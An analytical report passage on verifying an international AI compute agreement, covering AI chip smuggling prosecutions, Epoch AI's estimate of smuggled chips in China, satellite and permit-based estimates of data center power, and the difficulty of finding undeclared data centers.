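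Much of that total comes from smuggling that was only attempted. Citing the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. At $25,000 to $32,000 each, they would have cost $44 to $57 million, about a third of the total. The rest presumably includes orders that fell through and chips that agents intercepted. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the operation.

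Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN, and the export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Searching trade records for Nvidia model names, as C4ADS did, would have missed these shipments.

Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025, but prosecutors did not announce the case until December. Many of the court records were still inaccessible then, according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court set sentencing for February 18, 2026. When prosecutors announced the case, Gong and Yuan were in custody and no court had ruled on the accusations against them.

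### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves people who worked for or with Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian intermediary, which prosecutors call Company-1, allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

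Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a specific figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. They also allege that Company-1 diverted most of what it ordered for the defendants, which would mean at least $1.25 billion.

Epoch AI's figures for the case imply an average price of about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips, and $510 million would buy about 16,000, enough to fill 2,000 standard eight-chip servers. Yet an FBI official quoted in the same press release referred to "hundreds of servers", so even official statements about quantity need checking.

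Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space. The defendants also allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, a security camera allegedly recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial number labels and move them to the dummies.

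Dummy servers could also deceive treaty inspectors who only compared serial numbers with a register. Inspectors would need to switch on a random sample of the machines. If one server in ten were a dummy, testing 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His admission of a conspiracy is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the $2.5 billion figure. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ron Patel reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) that the trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused men deceived it.

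On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, in a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that technology was diverted on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unexplained gap in its chip count. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and used front companies to hide who the orders were for. Shao and Chang are fugitives.

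### What dealers told reporters

Court cases mostly show how chips leave legal supply chains. Outsiders depend heavily on reporters to learn what happens to the chips inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so some dealers advertise online.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported finding more than 70 distributors of the chips, 25 of which it had contacted. A month later the New York Times reported finding nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them, and its reporter had spoken to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips had been sold in about three months, a period when US rules also blocked Nvidia's H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of those sales.

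These surveys are a poor basis for estimating total smuggling. Two stores may advertise the same chips, and dealers may sell to each other, so some chips may be counted more than once. A large company that imports chips through its own shell company doesn't need to advertise, so reporters are unlikely to find it.

The Financial Times figure may also overlap with the Super Micro case, so adding the two amounts could count many chips twice. The figure covers a period that includes the weeks when the defendants allegedly diverted $510 million of servers, and the newspaper's sources repeatedly mentioned Super Micro products.

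### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed public attempt to turn this evidence into a total. It puts smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It includes only hardware that physically entered China. Every smuggled chip must leave a legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI separately estimated how much hardware left legal supply chains and how much reached Chinese users.

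Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with a list of reported cases, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89 percent of the total. Most of the quantities in these two cases are still allegations, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro purchases reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then reduces the total further to allow for inaccurate reports, and divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has been detected.

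The following simplified version uses the middle of each range.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: three-quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: half of 111,000 | 55,500 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,500 |
| Multiplied by 80 percent for accuracy of reports | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25 percent | 610,000 |

Epoch AI's full Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

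The December indictment could change the first two rows. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers. If the servers that Shao allegedly ordered were part of Company-1's $2.5 billion and also appeared in Megaspeed's import records, the list includes them twice.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips per dealer, or 118,000 chips in total. Some users import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI thinks dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to 144,000.

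For 2025, the estimate uses a wider range for the number of dealers and allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sales per dealer are the weakest input because the top of their range is almost 60 times the bottom.

Epoch AI then averages simulated totals from the two routes, giving more weight to diversion because the court cases contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still much closer to the resale figure, because both sets of totals include a few very high values.

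Suppose each route were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so that each had a median of 500,000. If you drew one number from each route and averaged them, the median of the possible averages would be 650,000. The average would be 300,000 only one time in nine, compared with one in three for a single route, so the range of likely results would narrow.

That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two routes are unrelated. Several brokers' deals appear in Epoch AI's evidence for both routes, and some of the Super Micro servers may have ended up with the dealers the Financial Times described, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

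### The detection rate

Nobody has measured the share of chip smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI chose a detection rate of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites rates of 25 and 33 percent. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. The table uses the 153,000 H100e from the simplified calculation and changes only the detection rate.

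| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% range for this rate of 10 to 80 percent in its main text, but 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent in a footnote. The footnote probably describes the actual model. If Epoch AI used a lognormal distribution, as it did for the number of dealers, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5 percent for the footnote's range and 28.3 percent for the main text's. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

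The estimated total can also jump when a single case becomes public. Prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment about six weeks before Epoch AI published its estimate. Without the indictment, the simplified calculation would have given about 270,000 H100e instead of 610,000, though the number of chips in China would have been the same. A careful estimator might have assumed a lower detection rate to allow for large undiscovered schemes, but would have had little basis for choosing that rate.

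More old cases have since emerged. In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. Lui's company is not on Epoch AI's April list.

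The detection rate should also rise if more people are looking for smuggling. Gerut reports that the US administration has requested enough money for fiscal 2027 to double its export control workforce. A rate that was right for 2025 could therefore be too low for 2027.

### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two earlier estimates reached broadly similar results. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, extended their work to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

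| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

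Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 and 30 percent higher than the others, but its compute figures are 54 percent higher in both years because it assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS estimate, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

The three estimates come largely from one model. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers and its usual range for sales per dealer from CNAS. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also gave Epoch AI feedback. If the dealers who spoke to reporters exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are probably too high.

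The intervals are also so wide that they would overlap under almost any circumstances. The top of the CNAS range for 2024 is 45 times the bottom.

Epoch AI's diversion route is more independent, since it starts from cases. Its median of 530,000 is reasonably close to the 700,000 from the resale route, but how close depends on the detection rate. The evidence does not rule out a rate of 19 percent, which would have made the two estimates almost equal, or a rate of 50 percent, which would have cut the diversion estimate to about 265,000.

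### Nvidia's denials

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed reports as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. Hsu's guilty plea that October showed that diversion had happened, and Sun also admitted to it in a plea a year later. The people Taiwan charged in August 2026 over illegal server exports reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Scribner reports that the US Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

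By May 2026 Nvidia was instead arguing, through a spokesperson who spoke to Gerut, that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems. The lack of support may make smuggled servers less valuable, but the reported prices suggest that buyers still wanted them. The broker known as William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, or $50,000 per chip.

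The prosecutions refute Huang's flat denial, but they fall far short of proving Epoch AI's total. The 1,776 chips in Hsu's plea deal equal about 0.3 percent of 660,000 H100e. A treaty body should be wary of a chip seller's assurances, since the seller profits from the sales, but it also should not assume that every dollar in an indictment represents chips that reached China.

### Evidence that arrives after the event

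The cases so far became public long after the shipments, too late to give the early warning that an agreement would need.

| Case | Shipments | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 to 14 months |
| Super Micro, the $510 million | Late April to mid-May 2025 | March 2026 | About 10 months |
| Greg Lui | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | At least 21 months |

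If the $510 million worth of servers had the same mix of chips as Epoch AI assumes for the whole Super Micro case, they contained about 29,000 H100e. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. Their owner could have completed seven training runs of that size before the indictment became public.

Some people knew much earlier, including Super Micro's compliance staff, who had already stopped some shipments, and the agents who arrested Hsu in the last month of the period covered by the plea. Investigators kept quiet to protect their cases. A lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years. An agreement could require governments to notify each other when they open an investigation, though prosecutors would probably object that a leak could let suspects escape or destroy evidence.

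Late evidence is more useful for checking a limit on a country's total stock of chips, because chips work for years. If a court establishes in 2026 that 16,000 chips entered a country in 2025, the verifiers can still add them to its total and demand to know where they are. The prospect of prison may also deter traders, but it would do less to deter a government that thought a year's head start in AI was worth the embarrassment of being caught later.

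An agreement could also make some of this evidence harder to gather. Dealers in China can talk to reporters partly because their trade is legal there. If China banned the sale of undeclared chips, dealers would have to hide from the police, and reporters would find fewer of them even if smuggling continued at the same rate.

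## Measuring known data centers from satellite images and permits

Large data centers are visible in satellite images, and their construction starts long before the chips arrive. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, workers began clearing land in November 2021 and the first building probably opened in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. A treaty body watching such a site could get two years' warning of new capacity, while court cases tend to come a year too late.

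Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power and compute of large data centers. The group estimates that these data centers hold about 46 percent of the world's AI compute. The method works fairly well for estimating how much electricity a known site can use. It is weaker for estimating the number of chips inside, and it reveals little about what the chips are doing.

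### What the images show

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters, sharp enough to show cleared land, new roads and the outlines of large buildings. Recognizing a data center's equipment requires pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or smaller.

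The fans on Omaha's cooling towers are 5.5 meters across, which is about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image, 11 pixels at 50-centimeter resolution, and 18 pixels at 30-centimeter resolution. A fan's airflow depends roughly on its area, and misjudging the diameter by one pixel would make the area wrong by nearly 20 percent at 50 centimeters and about 11 percent at 30 centimeters.

Sharp, recent images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so open-source analysts tend to follow construction with free images and buy better ones when equipment appears. A treaty body could afford many more of the sharp images. At $3,000 an image, photographing 300 declared sites every month would cost about $11 million a year, though clouds would spoil some images.

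### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data centers and warehouses are both large, low buildings with flat, pale roofs. Trucks and loading bays along the edges suggest a warehouse. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or beside the building. Generators are narrower boxes without fans, usually in a row. Substations in the US look like gray slabs covered with metal frames and cables, but those in China and the Gulf are often inside buildings.

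Cooling equipment is the most useful of these signs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a bank of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. Cooling equipment is a less useful sign below 10 MW, because a 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket.

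Some large data centers, including Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling fans outside. A data center of this design can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover the design, though the group expects it to become less practical as chips use more power.

A building with the right equipment may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to other kinds of computing. They also think a government could fairly easily hide any distinctive features of AI chip cooling.

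### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of a cooling system indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

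Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site states the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, each 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

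144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. However, the permit gives a flow of water, and converting that flow to heat assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If it cooled by 5 degrees, the same flow would carry away half as much heat. The permit therefore confirms that Epoch AI judged the size of the towers correctly, but neither figure measures the heat that Google's computers produce.

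The actual heat may be much lower than the towers' capacity. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the published formula would convert a capacity of 210.5 MW to at least 175 MW of IT power per building. That is more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each Omaha building, and its entry does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or planned to run them well below their nominal rating. At another site with seven towers per building, Epoch AI judged that two buildings were close to full capacity when vapor was coming from five towers at each. Five of Omaha's towers would still provide 150 MW, so spares alone cannot explain the difference.

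### From megawatts to chips

The next step depends on knowing which chips are in the building, and in most cases Epoch AI has to assume this. It uses the following formulas:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = chip quantity × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its ordinary processors and memory. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical 79 MW building that is like those at Omaha but contains only Nvidia chips.

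| Step | H100 | Blackwell, in a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the chip alone | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Power including both overheads | about 1,450 W | about 2,090 W |
| Chips in 79 MW | 54,000 | 38,000 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total compute | 54,000 H100e | 95,000 H100e |

A government could declare 54,000 H100s, replace them with Blackwells and gain about 75 percent more compute without adding a cooling tower. The building would look much the same from above, but inspectors inside would easily see the change, since the newer racks need pipes for liquid cooling.

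Epoch AI usually guesses the chip type from its estimates of what each company was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs, the v6e and the v7. Epoch AI gives all five existing and planned buildings at Omaha the same power, so differences in the compute it assigns them show the effect of the assumed chip type. Subtracting each cumulative total from the next gives the compute assigned to each building.

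| Omaha building | Estimated opening | IT power | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 (forecast) | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 (forecast) | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first with the same power, but none of that increase comes from the images. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, another part of the same database, gives 108,000 H100e for Omaha's first two buildings instead of 88,000, for the same power. Most likely, someone updated the assumed chips on one page and not the other.

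The estimates can also become circular. Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on Amazon's data centers. When it guesses which chips a building holds, it says it uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center analysis. A verifier comparing chip sales with data center capacity would also need to keep the two estimates independent.

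### How accurate the power estimates are

Equipment specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, but it has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Its predictions were nearly perfect in both. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures, such as power estimates based on a known number of chips. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

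The comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the largest error was originally bigger and Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A fair test would use sites that were not used in the tuning. Two true values are also too few to show how often the model fails. If it were badly wrong at a third of all sites, it would still have a 44 percent chance of getting the first two right.

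A 1.4-fold uncertainty is acceptable for an investor comparing cloud companies but large for a treaty body. A site estimated at 100 MW could have anywhere from 71 to 140 MW, and one site in five would fall outside its range. An extra 40 MW could run about 27,000 H100s, twice as many as a violator would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

Analysts can estimate a data center's power more accurately when they have several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center built for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of the site's capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. If the highest estimate were right, 147 MW would be 23 percent too low.

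Power estimates can also help clarify ambiguous chip counts. Industry sources sometimes refer to "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", which could mean 50,000 single chips, 50,000 pairs or 50,000 racks of 72. With a PUE of 1.4, these would need about 146 MW, 292 MW and 10.5 GW respectively. Only the first would fit in a building like those at Abilene.

Much larger errors can occur when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated its power use at 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for their size. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because no building that small could plausibly use so much power. An estimate only 50 percent too high might well have stayed in the database.

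### What permits add

American data centers need air quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel. Gas turbines need them too, at least when they are permanent. A permit application may list the capacity of each generator, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner, and it sometimes includes blueprints. Permits can also mention cooling towers. For example, the Nebraska environment department (NDEE) mentions emergency generators, a fire pump and cooling towers in its description of one data center permit.

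Many owners install enough backup generators to run the whole site, so adding up the generators' capacity gives an estimate of peak power that does not depend on fans. The largest AI data centers, which matter most, increasingly install less backup, so generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to their peak power.

A permit also describes a plan, which the owner may change or delay. For instance, Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and anyone relying on the original schedule would have expected the extra capacity too soon. Images show which equipment has arrived, but provide little information about buildings that nobody has started. Permits and images are therefore most useful together, which is a problem in countries where local authorities do not publish permits.

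### An unfinished frame in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with a company's announcements about a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna, a Gulf data center builder, said it had broken ground there on a site with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site, so Khazna had broken ground as it said.

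On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations at the eastern end. Later images show the steel frame nearing completion only around late August, when part of the eastern end was still bare. The federation's study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term, the announcement was at least four months early.

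The company had also promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but it later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so the original date was ambitious.

A series of satellite images could reveal whether a builder has exaggerated its progress to attract customers, or whether a government has understated progress to hide capacity. If monitoring starts before the roof goes on, the images may also show the floor layout, from which an analyst might estimate the number of server rows.

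### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local utility could supply it with power, so the company brought in gas turbines. Residents noticed them in the summer of 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) shows how little paperwork was available. The group, which brings environmental cases, had repeatedly failed to obtain documents about the turbines. One report had identified their model, apparently from satellite images posted by an X user with no connection to xAI.

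In April 2025 the law center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI had received permits for 15 in 2024 and was clearly violating them. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* also reported at the time that xAI had permission for 15.

The permit record contradicts both accounts. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the county health department found no permits for the site when the group asked in August 2024, and xAI did not apply for any until January 2025. That application covered 15 turbines, and the county approved it on July 2, 2025. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) independently reported that none of the turbines had a permit before then. When the photographs showed 35 turbines, xAI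 had applied for permission to run only 15 and had not yet received it.

County officials and the law center also disagreed about whether xAI needed a permit. The officials said that temporary turbines did not require one, and the Tri-State Defender reported that more than 30 had run under a 364-day exemption. The law center argued that no such exemption applied. A local pollution board voted 6–1 in December 2025 to end an appeal over the permit, after xAI had removed the extra turbines. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits.

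One flight was enough to count the turbines, but the dispute over which ones the rules covered lasted at least nine more months. A compute agreement could lead to similar disputes if it did not specify whether a limit applied to chips in storage or to servers that an owner called temporary.

By October 2025, a satellite image showed only 12 turbines at Colossus, which the federation took as evidence that xAI was keeping to its permit. That was reasonable for the one site, but xAI had also built a second Memphis data center and parked 27 turbines across the state line in Mississippi to power it, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Checking a limit on a company's or country's total would require images of every site.

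Colossus also allowed a rough test of the power estimates. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations. The federation's study inferred from an image that a third substation, about the same size as the larger of the two, could supply around 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. The cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate of 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so this was not a fully independent check of the method.

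### Capacity, operation and use

Lennart Heim, who estimated the number of TSMC dies that reached Huawei, argued with Konstantin Pilz in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their position, it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from the images. The federation agrees that satellites cannot see chips, but argues in its study that images can still provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and a broad estimate of capacity.

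The two sides mostly disagree about how useful a broad estimate is. Epoch AI's later work supports the federation on power capacity, at least for known sites with good permits or company statements. Heim and Pilz's objection to inferring chip types still holds, as the Omaha figures show. They were also right to distinguish consumption from capacity, since chillers look the same whether the servers are running or have not yet been delivered.

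Analysts infer that a site is operating from indirect signs. Epoch AI dated the opening of Omaha's first building to six months after workers finished the roof. For two buildings at other sites in its directory, it relied on vapor from cooling towers, which is easiest to see in cool, damp weather. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running because the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the site. Inspectors could hardly accuse a government of violating an agreement on that evidence.

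Thermal images provide more direct evidence of what is operating. When the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines at Colossus were running, the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. That flight, within about two weeks of the first photographs, found 33 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

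Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse flights over its own territory. Satellites avoid that problem but show less detail. In December 2025 the London company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal satellite image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu said the image distinguished active parts of the site from dormant ones and revealed activity in near real time. But the company had no working satellite then, and the image came from one whose camera had since failed, as Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026.

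The Rockdale site was a bitcoin mine, but its chillers and transformers gave off heat just as an AI data center's would. A thermal image can therefore show that computers are busy, but not what kind they are or which customer is using them. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but marks Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, often under secret arrangements, and a building's customers can change without any visible sign outside.

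Distinguishing training from other AI work would require measurements at much shorter intervals. Scher and Thiergart note that when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, thousands of chips started and stopped together, and the data center's power use instantly jumped or fell by tens of megawatts. A meter on the power line could record those swings, but a satellite that passes overhead occasionally would almost certainly miss them. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably disguise the swings by adding servers to the job gradually, with only a small loss of performance.

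## Searching for undeclared data centers

Epoch AI could count the cooling towers at Google's Omaha data center because it already knew the site was there. Nobody would announce a site built to break an agreement, so investigators would have to find it among all the other buildings in a country, possibly without a permit or a tip to start from.

Epoch AI finds most of the sites in its database through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier work. Its search for Amazon's data centers in Mississippi shows how much a lead helps. Epoch's researchers learned of the data centers from The New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana. Searching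 all of China would mean covering about 5,000 times the area of Madison County, which is about 1,900 square kilometers.

Researchers sometimes find data centers they weren't looking for. While studying a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But those companies hadn't hidden their data centers, which were in an obvious place for them.

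The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Up-to-date images are harder to get than old ones, and a finished data center changes little, so an analyst who misses its construction may later see nothing that stands out.

### The other 54 percent

Epoch AI's coverage figure for December 3, 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent. The group calculates this by comparing the compute at the listed sites with the world total from its chip sales database. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* reports that at the end of March 2026, the listed sites had 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26 percent.

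Both numbers are estimates. If the listed sites hold 15 million H100e and all the uncertainty is in the world total, coverage of 46 percent implies a total of 33 million, and the ends of the interval imply 19 million and 50 million. The unlisted compute would then be between 4 million and 35 million H100e. Even 4 million is about 300 times what a violator would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

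Nearly all of this compute is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not studied. The group mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Some chips in the sales total may still be in warehouses.

The database's coverage has expanded quickly. It began with 13 American data centers, which held about 15 percent of world compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of world compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 99 sites.

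New construction explains only part of the rise. Globaia (2026), which makes data visualizations, published a copy of the September data. In it, the listed sites already had about 9.1 million H100e at the start of April, whereas Epoch AI had counted 5.2 million for nearly the same date. Globaia's figure is somewhat too high because it spreads each site's growth evenly between observations. But much of the extra 3.9 million was probably in data centers that were already running in the spring and hadn't yet been added to the dataset.

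### Coverage of China

Coverage is much lower in China. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and its entries on *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) show at least five by early November.

| Site | Province or region | Estimated compute |
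|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 123,000 H100e |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 81,000 H100e |
| Huawei Wuhu | Anhui | 53,000 H100e |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 48,000 H100e |
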